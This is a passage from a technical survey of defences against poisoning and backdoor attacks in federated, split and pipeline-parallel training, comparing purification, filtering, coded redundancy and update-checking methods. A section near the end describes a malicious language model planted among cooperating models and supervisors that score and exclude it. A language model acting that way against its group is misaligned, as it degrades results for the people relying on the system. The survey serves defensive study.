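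The right amount of noise is hard to choose. After 300 steps the image keeps only 63 per cent of its strength under noise of 0.78, so the network has to generate more of the restored image itself. *NADD* (2026) describes this as the central trade-off in diffusion purification, because more noise removes stronger attacks but makes the cleaned image more likely to belong to a different class. MedFedPure adds more noise to images with a higher autoencoder reconstruction error.

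Even successful purification usually doesn't recover the original data exactly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes in images and found that they rarely restore the original image. More often, they smooth the change out or redirect it into something less harmful.

On a set of 3,000 brain scans divided among ten participants, MedFedPure classified 87.33 per cent of attacked scans correctly, compared with 49.50 per cent for pFedDef, a federated defence that trains on attacked examples. Both classified about 98 per cent of clean scans correctly. The results on CIFAR-10 are less clear, because the paper gives MedFedPure's accuracy under one attack as 69.13 per cent in the text and 51.43 per cent in a table. pFedDef scored 48 per cent, so the improvement was either about 21 percentage points or about 3. Karami and colleagues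 leave adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past the detector and purifier, to future work.

Diffusion purification would be hard to apply to the embeddings in HealSplit. It relies on the attack being small compared with the added noise, but an attacker can change an embedding by any amount. Enough noise to hide a very large change would also hide the rest of the information in the embedding, so the server would end up with a generated embedding that does not depend on the original sample.

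### Generators as judges

Some other defences against poisoning use a generator to make test data for deciding which participants to exclude, rather than to replace bad values. In *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025), the server generates labelled synthetic data and checks participants' updates against it, so the server does not need a clean dataset.

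*FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) does the same with embeddings. Each participant keeps its first layers private and uploads its classifier and a generator of embeddings. Unlike HealSplit's, this generator takes a label, so the server can choose which class of embedding to generate. The server averages the generators, produces embeddings of every class, and tests each participant's classifier on them. It excludes classifiers that are inaccurate or disagree too much with the others. Since the server averages the generators before it excludes anyone, malicious participants can still influence the embeddings used in the test.

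*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial updates to avoid excluding honest participants. The server reduces each update to two numbers, plots it as a point and looks for the dense group that contains a few participants it knows to be honest. Honest participants with unusual data may fall just outside this group. A generator places artificial points around the group's edge, and if these connect the group to an outlying update, the server accepts that update. It then discards the artificial points and averages only real updates. The artificial points couldn't replace corrupted updates because each contains only two numbers, while a real update contains millions of weights.

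The recent work closest to HealSplit's idea comes from collaborative perception, in which autonomous systems such as vehicles share what they sense. In *Diff-KD*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to restore the features that a system computes from corrupted observations, and a student network learns the restoration from a teacher. They designed it for degraded observations, not for deliberate poisoning, where a malicious participant could search for corruption that the restoration network would leave in place.

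## Discarding suspicious embeddings instead of replacing them

Many defences discard suspicious embeddings without trying to recover them. In vertical learning, the server can drop a customer's whole sample from the batch, including the honest embeddings from the mall and the video platform. SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL, both from 2026, do this. The server can also drop only the bank's suspicious embedding, which leaves a gap in the top model's input.

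### SecureSplit

In SecureSplit, Dou and colleagues have the server join each sample's embeddings into one vector and look for outliers within a batch. Attackers keep their changes small, so outliers are hard to spot from the distances between raw vectors. The server therefore first uses UMAP to reduce each vector to two numbers while keeping neighbours together. It then expands these back to the original length with a polynomial kernel, which uses higher-order combinations of the two numbers to exaggerate small differences.

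Next, the server takes the median Λ of each coordinate and finds R, the smallest radius around Λ that takes in at least half of the batch. Keeping only that half would waste many honest samples, so it enlarges the radius to

R_adp = (1 + 1/(α + σ)) R

where σ is the variance of the transformed vectors and α is 1.5 by default. If σ is 0.5, the radius grows by half. If σ is large, which Dou and colleagues take as a sign of an attack, it hardly grows at all. The server drops every sample outside the radius.

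In the paper's tests with one attacker among four participants, who poisoned 1 per cent of the training samples, SecureSplit cut average attack success from 73 to 5 per cent and raised accuracy from 78 to 81 per cent. VFLIP did worse on both measures. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knew the filter's median and radius and searched for the strongest trigger that would still pass. This attack succeeded 5 to 8 per cent of the time, and 14 per cent with three attackers among eight participants. However, the search varied only the trigger's strength, not its shape.

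SecureSplit needs most samples to be clean but doesn't need most participants to be honest, so it can work with only two participants, such as a bank and a retailer. VFLIP's vote can never flag anyone in that setting. Attack success stayed at or below 10 per cent in tests of SecureSplit with two to eight participants.

The ablation on CIFAR-10 gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by discarding honest data. Keeping only the nearest half of the transformed vectors cut average attack success to 3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the enlarged radius, but accuracy was 80 per cent instead of 85. The transformation matters more, since filtering the raw vectors left attack success at 45 to 70 per cent.

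The design's use of a single median for all classes is a weakness. UMAP tends to place classes in separate clusters, so the samples farthest from the centre may just belong to an unusual class. The high overall accuracy suggests that this did little harm on four datasets with fairly even classes, but a rare class could lose most of its samples without lowering overall accuracy much.

### ProtoGuard-SL

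ProtoGuard-SL, which Shui and colleagues released in April 2026, compares each sample only with others that have the same label. The server can do this in vertical learning because it holds the labels. It first computes a prototype p_c for each class, the coordinate-wise median of that class's joined embeddings. It then describes each embedding E_k by its cosine similarity to every prototype:

v_k = [cos(E_k, p_1), …, cos(E_k, p_C)]

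Suppose there are three classes, airplane, bird and frog, and a typical airplane has similarities (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) to their prototypes. A triggered airplane might have (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). It is as close to the airplane prototype as a typical airplane, but less similar to bird and more similar to frog. The server measures this difference as the distance s_k between v_k and the median v of the class, here about 0.42.

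The last step borrows from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that rely on ranks and so need no assumption about how the scores are distributed. For a class with n samples, the server computes

p_k = (number of samples in the class with a score of at least s_k + 1)/(n + 1)

and keeps the sample if p_k > α. The usual conformal test compares new scores with scores from clean data, and α is then the false-alarm rate. Here the server ranks the suspicious samples against each other, so α is simply the share of each class that it throws away. In a class of 500 with the default α of 0.5, it drops 249 samples whether or not anyone is attacking.

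Shui and colleagues varied α on CIFAR-10. The table gives the range over three attacks, in per cent.

| α | Dropped from each class | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 30 | 74–82 | 46–69 |
| 0.5 | about 50 | 83–85 | 3–6 |
| 0.7 | about 70 | 82–83 | 4–7 |
| 0.9 | about 90 | 52–57 | 3–9 |

The poisoning rate of 5 per cent may explain the sudden improvement at 0.5. If the rate refers to the whole training set, as it does in SecureSplit, an attacker who poisons only the target class has poisoned half of that class. The filter would then have to drop at least 50 per cent to remove every poisoned sample, so dropping 30 per cent would leave some behind. A median also becomes unreliable when about half the samples are poisoned, so an attacker who poisoned slightly more might cause the filter to discard honest samples instead.

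The table also shows that discarding much of the data had little effect on accuracy. Dropping 70 per cent of every class lowered accuracy by about two points compared with dropping half, and accuracy collapsed only at 90 per cent. A sample dropped in one round may return in a later one, so the model was probably trained on more of the data than these shares suggest.

The accuracy figures in both papers warrant some caution. They report 77 to 84 per cent on CIFAR-10 without a defence, using fully connected bottom models, which usually do badly on photographs. Hu and colleagues got 64 to 68 per cent with the same number of participants and a much stronger network, ResNet-18. Differences in training might explain part of the gap, but one would expect ResNet-18 to score higher.

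### Changing the labels or retraining the top model

Hu and colleagues describe FILTER, published in March 2026, as removing poisoned samples. It doesn't restore embeddings, but it doesn't exactly discard them either. The server lets the attack proceed for most of training and then, at epoch 85 of 100, starts a second top model from scratch. It trains this model on the 15 per cent of each batch on which the first model has the highest loss, because a model with a backdoor is unusually confident about triggered samples. It then raises that share towards 90 per cent, choosing the samples with the highest values of

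L_old/|L_old − L_new|

where L_old and L_new are the two models' losses. A triggered sample with losses of 0.1 and 2.1 scores 0.05, while a clean one with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.5. In the final epochs the server shuffles the labels of the lowest-scoring tenth and trains on them too, to break any remaining link between the trigger and the target class. A separate filter gives random labels to groups of nearly identical embeddings.

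With two participants on CIFAR-10, FILTER cut VILLAIN's success rate from 91.0 to 10.5 per cent, while accuracy fell from 72.3 to 70.7 per cent. When FILTER left out samples but skipped the final relabelling, the attack still succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time. FILTER was weaker against the BadVFL attack of Naseri and colleagues, which succeeded 23 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 32 per cent on CINIC-10.

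UBD (universal backdoor defence) repairs the top model after training and leaves the embeddings unchanged. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, split the correctly classified training samples of each class into two clusters and treat the smaller one as suspicious. They estimate the trigger as the average suspicious embedding minus the average clean embedding of the same class. They assume the target is the class whose estimated trigger most often makes the model misclassify. The server then adds that trigger to clean embeddings and trains the top model to give them their correct labels. This requires a clean set, for which they used 5 per cent of the training data.

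UBD reduced VILLAIN's success rate on CINIC-10 from 99.9 to 5.7 per cent, although its detector caught only 53 per cent of the poisoned samples and falsely flagged 44 per cent of the clean ones. Discarding the flagged samples would have removed nearly half of the clean ones and left nearly half of the poisoned ones. UBD can work with such a poor detector because it needs only an average difference between two groups, so errors on individual samples partly cancel out.

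### Filling the gap that a participant leaves

Dropping whole samples doesn't help if the bank poisons everything it sends, or if a customer needs a prediction now. The server then has to work without the bank's embedding, and the simplest option is to set it to zero. Sun, Du and colleagues (2023) tried this on CIFAR-10 with two participants in *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties*. Accuracy fell from 74.53 per cent to 51.24 per cent when one participant left. The remaining participant would have done better by training alone, which gave 62.84 per cent. The top model had learned to rely on combinations of features from both parties, and it had never been trained on inputs with one party's embedding set to zero.

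Sun and colleagues address this with party-wise dropout. In each training step the server leaves out participant k's embedding with probability p_k, so the model trains on every combination of participants. If the mall runs the server and leaves out the bank and the video platform with probability 0.3 each, both are present in 49 per cent of steps, one is missing in 42 per cent, and both are missing in 9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, party-wise dropout raised accuracy by more than 8 points after a participant left.

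A model can also average the embeddings it receives instead of joining them end to end, as Valdeira, Wang and Chi (2024) do in *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference*. The average has the same length however many participants respond, so a missing embedding leaves no gap to fill. Training on varying groups of participants teaches the bottom models to produce embeddings that work when averaged. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved by 19.3 per cent when each of four participants was present half the time, and by 9.5 per cent when none was missing. They attribute the second improvement to a regularising effect like that of dropout.

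Complementary knowledge distillation provides a proper fallback model. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Complementary Knowledge Distillation for Robust and Privacy-Preserving Model Serving*, start by training a local model f on the label holder's own features. The other participants learn only to correct its errors. If f gives a probability ŷ and the true label is y, their training target is

r = (y − ŷ)/(ŷ(1 − ŷ))

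For a customer who did buy, r is 1.25 if the mall's model gave a probability of 0.8, and 5 if it gave 0.2. The final prediction adds the corrections h_k from the participants that responded:

f + 1.5 × (Σ λ_k h_k)/(Σ λ_k)

Each weight λ_k reflects how useful participant k is. If the bank's weight is 0.6 and the video platform's is 0.4, the platform's correction gets full weight when the bank is absent. If neither responds, the server uses f alone. During training, distillation also teaches f to imitate the joint model and each participant to imitate the combined correction.

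On Criteo, a dataset of advert clicks, performance declined gently as participants disappeared. Gao and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random clicked advert above a random unclicked one. AUC was 76.6 per cent with four helpers, 74.5 with one and 72.5 with none. A model trained with party-wise dropout scored 70.8 with no helpers, below the 72.2 of a model that had never collaborated.

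These tests cover absent participants, and Gao and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious ones. A server could use the method by treating a flagged bank as absent, but the bank may already have influenced the local model through distillation.

### When replacing could beat dropping

In split federated learning, dropping two of ten equally large participants loses a fifth of the samples and leaves the rest whole. In vertical learning, dropping even one participant leaves every sample incomplete, so a server that accepts only complete samples has nothing left to train on. Dropping only the samples with a flagged embedding can still lose a third of the honest data. With eight participants and a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of each one's embeddings at random, only 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, of honest samples have no flag. Most of the others have just one flagged embedding.

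Incomplete records cause the same problem even without an attacker. *High-Dimensional Assisted Learning for Vertically Distributed Data with Blockwise Missingness* (2026) describes 277 records from an Alzheimer's study, only 92 of which are complete. In *Deep Latent Variable Model based Vertical Federated Learning with Flexible Alignment* (2025), methods that trained only on complete samples tended to lose accuracy as the number of participants rose from 4 to 12.

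So there is a strong case for keeping incomplete samples in vertical learning, but a weaker one for generating the missing part. An embedding that the server reconstructs from the mall's and the video platform's data contains no information about the customer beyond what those two already sent, so a top model trained to handle missing embeddings could, in principle, do as well. Reconstruction does have practical advantages, since it works with an existing top model and the autoencoder can learn from unlabelled samples. The server could also recover information that only the bank has if the corrupted embedding still contains the real one. VILLAIN, for example, adds a pattern to the real embedding, and a server that knew the pattern could subtract it. UBD estimates such a pattern but doesn't use it this way.

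For split federated learning, the argument against replacement is stronger. HealSplit's generator trains only on retained embeddings, so it adds no new observations. Suppose generated embeddings make up a share s of a batch. The average gradient is then

(1 − s)g_r + s g_g

where g_r and g_g are the averages over retained and generated embeddings. If the generator reproduces the retained data perfectly, g_g equals g_r on average, and the server takes the same expected step as if it had dropped the suspicious embeddings. If the generator is imperfect, the step changes, usually for no good reason. Some distortion may help, as slightly altered copies of images often do in training, but that would be an argument for generating extra data with or without an attack.

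Generated embeddings can keep batches full, which matters for networks that compute statistics over a batch, and they can rebalance classes. If an attacker poisons half of the airplanes and the server drops them, the server is left with half as many airplanes as dogs. But the server can also correct this imbalance by drawing more clean samples or giving the remaining airplanes double weight. A generator is worth using only if it works better than these methods.

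The most serious drawback of dropping suspicious embeddings is that false alarms remove honest data, especially from rare classes, whose honest members look unusual to a detector. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease and the detector flags 40 of them by mistake. Dropping those patients removes 0.4 per cent of the data but 40 per cent of the evidence about the disease, and overall accuracy would barely change. A generator trained on the other 60 patients can produce 40 replacements but can't recover what was distinctive about the missing patients. Reconstructing the embeddings from other participants' data about the same patients could preserve some of that information.

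Hu and colleagues' results on Bank Marketing may show what happens when a model fails to recognise a rare class. Most customers in that dataset turned down the bank's offer. Under FILTER, accuracy was 88.1 or 88.2 per cent and attack success was zero against all four attacks. Several unrelated defences in the same comparison also scored 88.1 per cent with zero attack success. Most likely, all these models predicted "no" for nearly everyone, so they would resist the backdoor but miss most of the customers who would accept the offer.

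### The experiment that would decide it

A fair comparison would use one detector and change only what the server does with the flagged embeddings. One version would drop them, another would replace them with generated ones, and a third would use an oracle that supplies the true values. The oracle is easy to build in a simulation because the experimenter can save each embedding before the attacker changes it. A fourth version should replace the flagged embeddings with repeated clean samples, to separate the benefit of the generator from the benefit of a full batch. For vertical learning, the test would also need a top model trained to handle missing embeddings.

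Accurate recovery could improve on dropping embeddings by at most the difference between dropping and the oracle. If that difference is small, a better generator is hardly worth building. The experiment should report accuracy for each class and how often triggered inputs get the right label, and it should vary the detector's misses and false alarms separately. HealSplit's ablation doesn't include a version that only drops embeddings, and the comparison of SecureSplit with VFLIP changes both the detector and the response to what it flags.

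ProtoGuard-SL's results suggest that recovering discarded embeddings would help little on CIFAR-10. Even with about half of every class dropped, the defended model was more accurate than the undefended one trained on everything. Recovery could help more on a small medical dataset.

The closest comparisons between discarding and replacing come from research on missing data, where the server knows exactly which values are absent, as if it had a perfect detector. *Data Privatization in Vertical Federated Learning with Client-wise Missing Problem* (2025) compares dropping incomplete samples, filling gaps with averages and generating complete synthetic datasets. In simulations with linear and logistic regression, the synthetic data generally gave the smallest errors, although its simplest version did worse with logistic regression and when whether a value was missing depended on other data. In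 *Secure Vertical Federated Learning Under Unreliable Connectivity* (2023), padding an absent participant's embedding kept training close to its normal speed, while discarding the whole round slowed it.

Completion can work very well when participants' data overlap. With 90 per cent of features missing from a dataset of faces, *X-VFL* (2025) reached 88.32 per cent accuracy when participants worked together and 88.15 per cent when one predicted alone. Predicting alone lowered other methods' accuracy by over 20 points. This is a favourable case because parts of a face are easy to infer from each other. None of these experiments includes an attacker who chooses which values to corrupt, or a detector that makes mistakes.

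### Excluding malicious language models

Discarding is simpler when participants are language models that exchange text, because each model's answer is complete on its own. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, added a malicious model to a group of five specialists. In some groups the models debated or gave each other feedback, while in others a router picked one model for each question. In one defence, a supervisor (another language model or a model trained to score answers) scored every model's first answers and disabled the lowest-scoring models. In another, the models in a debate voted on which to exclude. On average these defences recovered about 95 per cent of the original performance. On CocoNot, which tests whether models refuse requests they should refuse, recovery averaged 89 per cent and fell to about 75 per cent in the worst case. Exclusion can also raise performance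 above its original level. In one debate the CocoNot score fell from 0.298 to 0.200 when the malicious model joined, then rose to 0.365 with a supervisor, which may have helped by disabling weak honest models too.

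## Correcting poisoned gradients and activations during training

A server can recover a corrupted gradient exactly if enough other machines have computed the same gradient from the same data. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows how many machines this takes in ordinary distributed training, where one operator owns all the data and can send the same examples to several machines. A server in federated learning cannot do this, so it has to use weaker evidence, such as what a participant sent in earlier rounds.

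### Computing every gradient several times

In each round the server needs the sum of the gradients for a batch of examples. Up to s machines may send arbitrary values, and they may collude and know the data, the algorithm and the defence. Chen and colleagues proved that the server is guaranteed to recover the true sum only if the machines compute each gradient at least 2s + 1 times. With one attacker and only two copies, the server might receive 4 from one machine and 9 from the other and be unable to tell which is correct. The same happens with 2s copies if s machines send the same false value. With one more copy, the correct values are in the majority.

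The simplest scheme that meets this limit is the repetition code. Suppose six machines have to compute six gradients, with values 2, −1, 3, 1, 0 and 2, and one machine may be malicious. Machines 1 to 3 each compute the first three gradients and send their sum, 4. Machines 4 to 6 do the same with the other three and send 3. If machine 2 sends 400 instead, the server receives (4, 400, 4) and (3, 3, 3), takes the majority value in each group and adds them to get 7. This is exactly what it would have got without an attack, so the trained model is also the same. The machines performed 18 gradient computations instead of 6. (The vote requires honest machines to return identical numbers, so they must all do the arithmetic in the same way.)

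The machines don't have to work in separate groups. Chen and colleagues also sketch a case with four gradients and four machines, where each machine computes three gradients and sends one weighted sum of them. These weights, for example, would work:

A = 3g₁ + 2g₂ + g₃

B = g₂ + 2g₃ + 3g₄

C = −g₁ + g₃ + 2g₄

D = −2g₁ − g₂ + g₄

Any two of these messages are enough to calculate g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄. If the gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the true sum is 10. The last column shows what happens when machine B sends 50 instead of 20.

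| Messages used | Formula for the sum | All honest | B lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (A + B)/3 | 10 | 20 |
| A and C | (A + C)/2 | 10 | 10 |
| A and D | A + D | 10 | 10 |
| B and C | B − C | 10 | 40 |
| B and D | (B − D)/2 | 10 | 25 |
| C and D | C − D | 10 | 10 |

The three pairs without B agree, while the three pairs with B give three different answers. The server can therefore recover the true sum and identify B as the machine that sent a false value.

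Trying every combination is impractical with many machines. Chen and colleagues' cyclic code arranges the gradients in a circle, gives each machine 2s + 1 consecutive ones and derives the weights from a Fourier transform. Uncorrupted messages contribute nothing to certain components of the transform, so any nonzero value there comes from the attackers. The server uses those components to solve a small system of equations that identifies which machines sent corrupted messages, then calculates the sum from the other messages.

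### The cost of the copies

Chen and colleagues timed both codes on 45 machines training ResNet-152, a large image classifier, with five attackers, so each gradient needed 11 copies. They compared the codes with plain averaging and with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors. The table gives seconds per round.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
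|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75.0 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

With the repetition code, the machines spent nearly 13 times as long computing gradients as in plain training, but a round took only 2.3 times as long, because plain training spends most of its time on communication. DRACO's speed advantage over the geometric median is less convincing, because it comes almost entirely from the 212 seconds the server spent calculating the median. A much faster median algorithm would reverse it. DRACO's accuracy advantage doesn't depend on how fast the median is calculated. When attackers reversed and enlarged their gradients on CIFAR-10, DRACO reached 90 per cent accuracy and training with the geometric median never did.

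The number of times the machines must compute each gradient depends on the number of attackers, not their share of the machines. With 20 attackers among 100 machines, the machines would have to compute every gradient 41 times. The coordinate-wise median can tolerate the same share of attackers without extra gradient computation, though it doesn't return the true sum of the gradients.

Chen and colleagues suggested that accepting an approximate sum might reduce the redundant computation. DETOX, a 2019 scheme by Shashank Rajput and three of the four DRACO researchers, does this by having machines vote in small groups and then applying a robust rule to the winning values. In the example with 45 machines, groups of three would need three copies of each gradient instead of 11. Five attackers could outvote the honest machines in at most two of the 15 groups, and a median over the 15 winning values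 can withstand two bad ones. If the server formed the groups at random, the attackers would control fewer than one group on average.

A server can also save computation by correcting gradients only when a check finds a disagreement. If there are at most s attackers, and s + 1 machines compute the same gradient and return the same value, at least one of them is honest, so the value is correct. The server needs more copies only when the values differ. With five attackers, a round without an attack takes six copies of each gradient instead of 11. When the values do differ, the extra copies also expose at least one attacker, which the server can exclude, so s attackers can force the extra work at most s times.

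Even with these savings, the approach is unsuitable for private data. In a data centre, an extra copy only adds computation, because the operator can already read every record. To protect against one attacker, hospitals would have to give each patient's record to two other hospitals, either of which could be the attacker. Protection against five attackers would require 11 hospitals to hold each record.

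Repetition also corrects only false computation, so voting does not fix a wrong label in the training data. This matters little when the operator has checked the data, but it matters in federated learning, where each participant supplies both the data and the computation.

### Predicting a participant's next update

In federated learning, the server has each participant's earlier updates, which other participants can't alter. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, use these updates in a defence called VERT. They call it a "vertical solution" because it looks back over time, but it is for horizontal federated learning. An honest participant trains on the same data in every round, so they expect its updates to change in a regular way that a network can learn to predict. The server judges each participant mainly by its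 own past updates, so in principle VERT doesn't need an honest majority.

For participant k, the server first combines the participant's last update g_k with the last global update g:

A ⊙ g_k + B ⊙ g

A and B contain one learned weight for each position in the update, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A fixed layer then compresses the result to 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network predicts the next update in the same compressed form. The network trains on the last ten rounds. When the real update arrives, the server compresses it too and measures its cosine similarity to the prediction. It keeps the κ participants with the highest similarity and combines their updates using averaging or Krum.

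VERT therefore discards the poisoned updates it detects rather than repairing them. Its prediction couldn't replace a discarded update, since the prediction has 128 numbers and the model for MNIST has 21,840 weights. The server makes substitutions only in the stored history, where it replaces each rejected update with the global update so that the network doesn't learn to predict poisoned updates.

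Wang and colleagues tested VERT with 100 participants, of whom 80 or 90 were malicious. The table gives the model's highest accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, first with 80 malicious participants and then with 90. The last two attacks make small, calculated changes that are hard to recognise as outliers.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | VERT, then averaging | VERT, then Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
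| Random noise | 16.5, 16.4 | 51.0, 49.6 | 58.3, 81.1 | 42.7, 15.2 |
| Model replacement | 12.1, 11.4 | 42.1, 58.8 | 19.0, 12.5 | 50.8, 50.9 |
| Min-Max | 9.6, 9.8 | 9.8, 9.8 | 10.3, 11.5 | 59.6, 63.8 |
| A Little Is Enough | 11.4, 10.3 | 10.3, 10.3 | 12.4, 19.6 | 62.1, 42.5 |

VERT followed by Krum reached 42 to 64 per cent accuracy on MNIST against the last two attacks, while the older defences did no better than guessing. That is impressive with so few honest participants, but still poor for MNIST, where even simple networks usually exceed 95 per cent. No version of VERT exceeded 19 per cent against these attacks on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent. The results also look unstable, since VERT with averaging did much better against 90 attackers than against 80 under random noise.

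The experiments gave VERT an advantage by setting κ just below the number of honest participants. With 80 participants selected per round and 80 per cent of them malicious, about 16 were honest, and the server kept 15. With 90 selected and 90 per cent malicious, about nine were honest, and it kept eight. A server could not have chosen κ so well without knowing the number of attackers, yet Wang and colleagues say that VERT does not need this number and call Krum's need for it unrealistic.

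Attackers may also be easy to predict, since a participant that sends the same false update in every round is more regular than any honest one. *FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) reports this problem with FLDetector, an older defence that also relies on consistency over time. Against an attack that pulls the model towards a fixed random model, FLDetector flagged every honest participant and none of the malicious ones. The paper did not test VERT, but VERT depends on much the same assumption.

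### Checking whether an update came from training

FedREDefense, Xie and colleagues' own method, ignores whether an update is regular and checks whether training could have produced it. For each participant, the server keeps about ten artificial examples with labels, which start out as random noise. It trains a copy of the global model on them for five steps and compares the resulting change in the weights, ĝ, with the update g that the participant sent:

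e = ‖ĝ − g‖² / ‖g‖²

The server then adjusts the artificial examples to reduce the error e and repeats the process. An error of 0 means the examples reproduce the update perfectly, and an error of 1 means they do no better than assuming the weights didn't change. Honest updates usually ended between 0 and 0.3, and poisoned ones between 0.7 and 1. The server stops adjusting when the error falls below 0.6. If it can't get the error that low, it discards the update and permanently expels the participant.

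The reconstruction is only a test. It approximates the received update, including any poison, so it does not show what an honest participant would have sent.

With 28 malicious participants among 100, the method detected all of them in their first round and expelled no honest ones, under seven attacks on three datasets. Detection on CIFAR-10 stayed perfect with 72 malicious participants, because the server tests each update separately and the test is not affected when attackers are in the majority.

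These results also suggest that repairing the corrupted updates could add little accuracy here. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 61.5 per cent without an attack, while FedREDefense reached between 60.6 and 61.2 per cent with 28 attackers expelled. Restoring the exact updates that those 28 participants should have sent would probably have gained less than one point. On CINIC, a harder image dataset, the gap was between 1 and 1.5 points. Both datasets were divided very unevenly among participants, which should have made each participant's data harder to do without.

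FedREDefense can't detect an attacker who trains properly on false data. In one test, malicious participants changed every label to the next class and trained normally. Their updates went undetected, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 53.0 per cent. An adaptive version also multiplied each update by the largest factor that kept the error below the threshold, usually between 1 and 2, and accuracy fell to 47.0 per cent. Xie and colleagues consider these attacks mild compared with those their method stops. That is fair, since plain averaging scored only 21.8 per cent under one direct attack, but a loss of 14 points is still serious.

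### Keeping part of a malicious neighbour's contribution

Expelling a participant also loses any useful data it had. *Gradient Purification* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which honest participants have only the digits 0 to 5. A malicious participant has 6s and 9s with false labels, but also 7s and 8s with correct ones. If the others exclude it and start again, their model never learns to recognise a 7 or an 8.

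Their defence, GPD, is for decentralised federated learning, which has no server. Participants exchange model weights and gradients directly with their neighbours, and each does its own averaging. Participant i has model weights θ_i and a tracking variable γ_i, a running estimate of the average gradient across the network, which it uses to update θ_i. GPD adds a record for each neighbour j:

β_ij = Σ w_ij γ_j, summed over all rounds so far

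Here w_ij is the weight i gave to j in each round, so the record contains all of j's contributions to i's gradients.

Participant i lowers a neighbour's weight when their tracking variables disagree. It calculates exp(−‖γ_j − γ_i‖) for each neighbour and for itself, rescales these scores to sum to 1, and averages each score with the old weight. Suppose i has three neighbours, so all four participants start with a weight of 0.25. If one neighbour's values are so far off that its score is almost zero, its weight halves each round, to 0.125, 0.063, 0.031 and 0.016. The cutoff is a tenth of the starting weight, or 0.025, so i excludes this neighbour after four rounds. It then leaves the neighbour's whole record out of its tracking variable, but keeps its model weights.

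GPD down-weights a suspicious neighbour and later cancels its recorded gradients, but it doesn't estimate what an honest neighbour would have sent. Both the useful and harmful parts of the suspicious neighbour's contribution remain in the model weights. Li and colleagues expect further training with honest gradients to remove the harmful patterns and preserve the useful ones.

Their own example gives reason to doubt this. The remaining participants have no 7s or 8s, and a network that trains only on the digits 0 to 5 tends to stop predicting anything else, so it may forget what GPD was meant to save. A backdoor could last longer, because honest examples never contain the trigger and training on them does little to remove it.

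The cancellation isn't exact either, at least in the equations as printed. After excluding a neighbour, i sets its tracking variable to its current gradient, plus the records of the remaining participants, minus the sum of its own past tracking variables. Li and colleagues' proof relies on the last two terms cancelling out across the honest participants. Suppose i has only one neighbour, gives itself and the neighbour weights of one half, and has a tracking variable of 4 in the first round. Its record for itself is then 2, so if it dropped the neighbour at that point, 2 − 4 = −2 would be left over. The proof works only if the honest participants' weights already added up to 1 while the attacker still had a share.

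Li and colleagues report that GPD was more accurate than earlier defences, especially when participants had different kinds of data. GPD may help even if the cancellation is only approximate, because it avoids restarting training from scratch.

### Checking what passes between the stages of a model

Some projects train language models over the internet on computers that belong to strangers. A large model doesn't fit on one such computer, so the operator splits it into stages of a few layers each. A worker at one stage sends its activations (the outputs of its layers) to a worker at the next, and gradients travel back. This method, called pipeline parallelism, resembles split learning, except that the workers contribute computing power instead of private data.

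The operator could therefore have workers repeat each other's computations, but this would make training much slower. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, calculate that giving every worker a duplicate would halve the speed of training in their set-up, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second. If the two copies disagreed, the operator would know only that one of the workers had sent a false value, not which one. Correcting the value without further computation would take three copies.

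SENTINEL uses history instead. Trusted computers called verifiers sit between the stages and see everything that passes. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations:

m_t = 0.9 m_(t−1) + 0.1 × (average activation across the workers at that stage)

It keeps a similar average for gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 steps, so the averages initially contain no poisoned values.

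After that, the verifier compares each worker's output with the running average from the previous step, using four measures of distance, including the average absolute difference and the share of numbers whose sign differs. It flags an output if any distance is too far from the median of recent ones. SENTINEL sets this limit as a multiple of the width of the range that holds the middle half of recent distances. If that range runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and the median is 1.0, the verifier would flag anything below 0.7 or above 1.3 with the conventional multiple of 1.5. SENTINEL adjusts the multiple during training to keep false alarms rare.

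A worker is excluded after five violations, or after a single violation about 100 times the threshold. One hundred consecutive steps without a violation cancel one earlier violation. If more than half of the workers at a stage look abnormal at once, the verifier treats this as a change in the data or the model and flags no workers.

When a verifier rejects an activation, it still passes it on, and the later stages compute with it as usual, so the attacker sees no sign of detection. The verifier also warns later verifiers so that they don't blame honest workers for the resulting corrupted values. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the workers on that batch the running average of past gradients instead of the gradients computed from the poisoned activation. This substitutes for the batch's correct gradients rather than recovering them, because the average contains no information about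 the batch.

Substituting the gradient may not remove all the damage, because a layer computes its weight update by multiplying the gradient it receives by the incoming activation, which is still poisoned. When Dolatabadi and colleagues adapted SENTINEL to SWARM, a system that sends each batch through whichever workers are free, they replaced the gradients with zeros and found training more stable. This may be because multiplying by zero removes the poisoned activation's effect on the weights, though it also in effect discards the batch at those stages.

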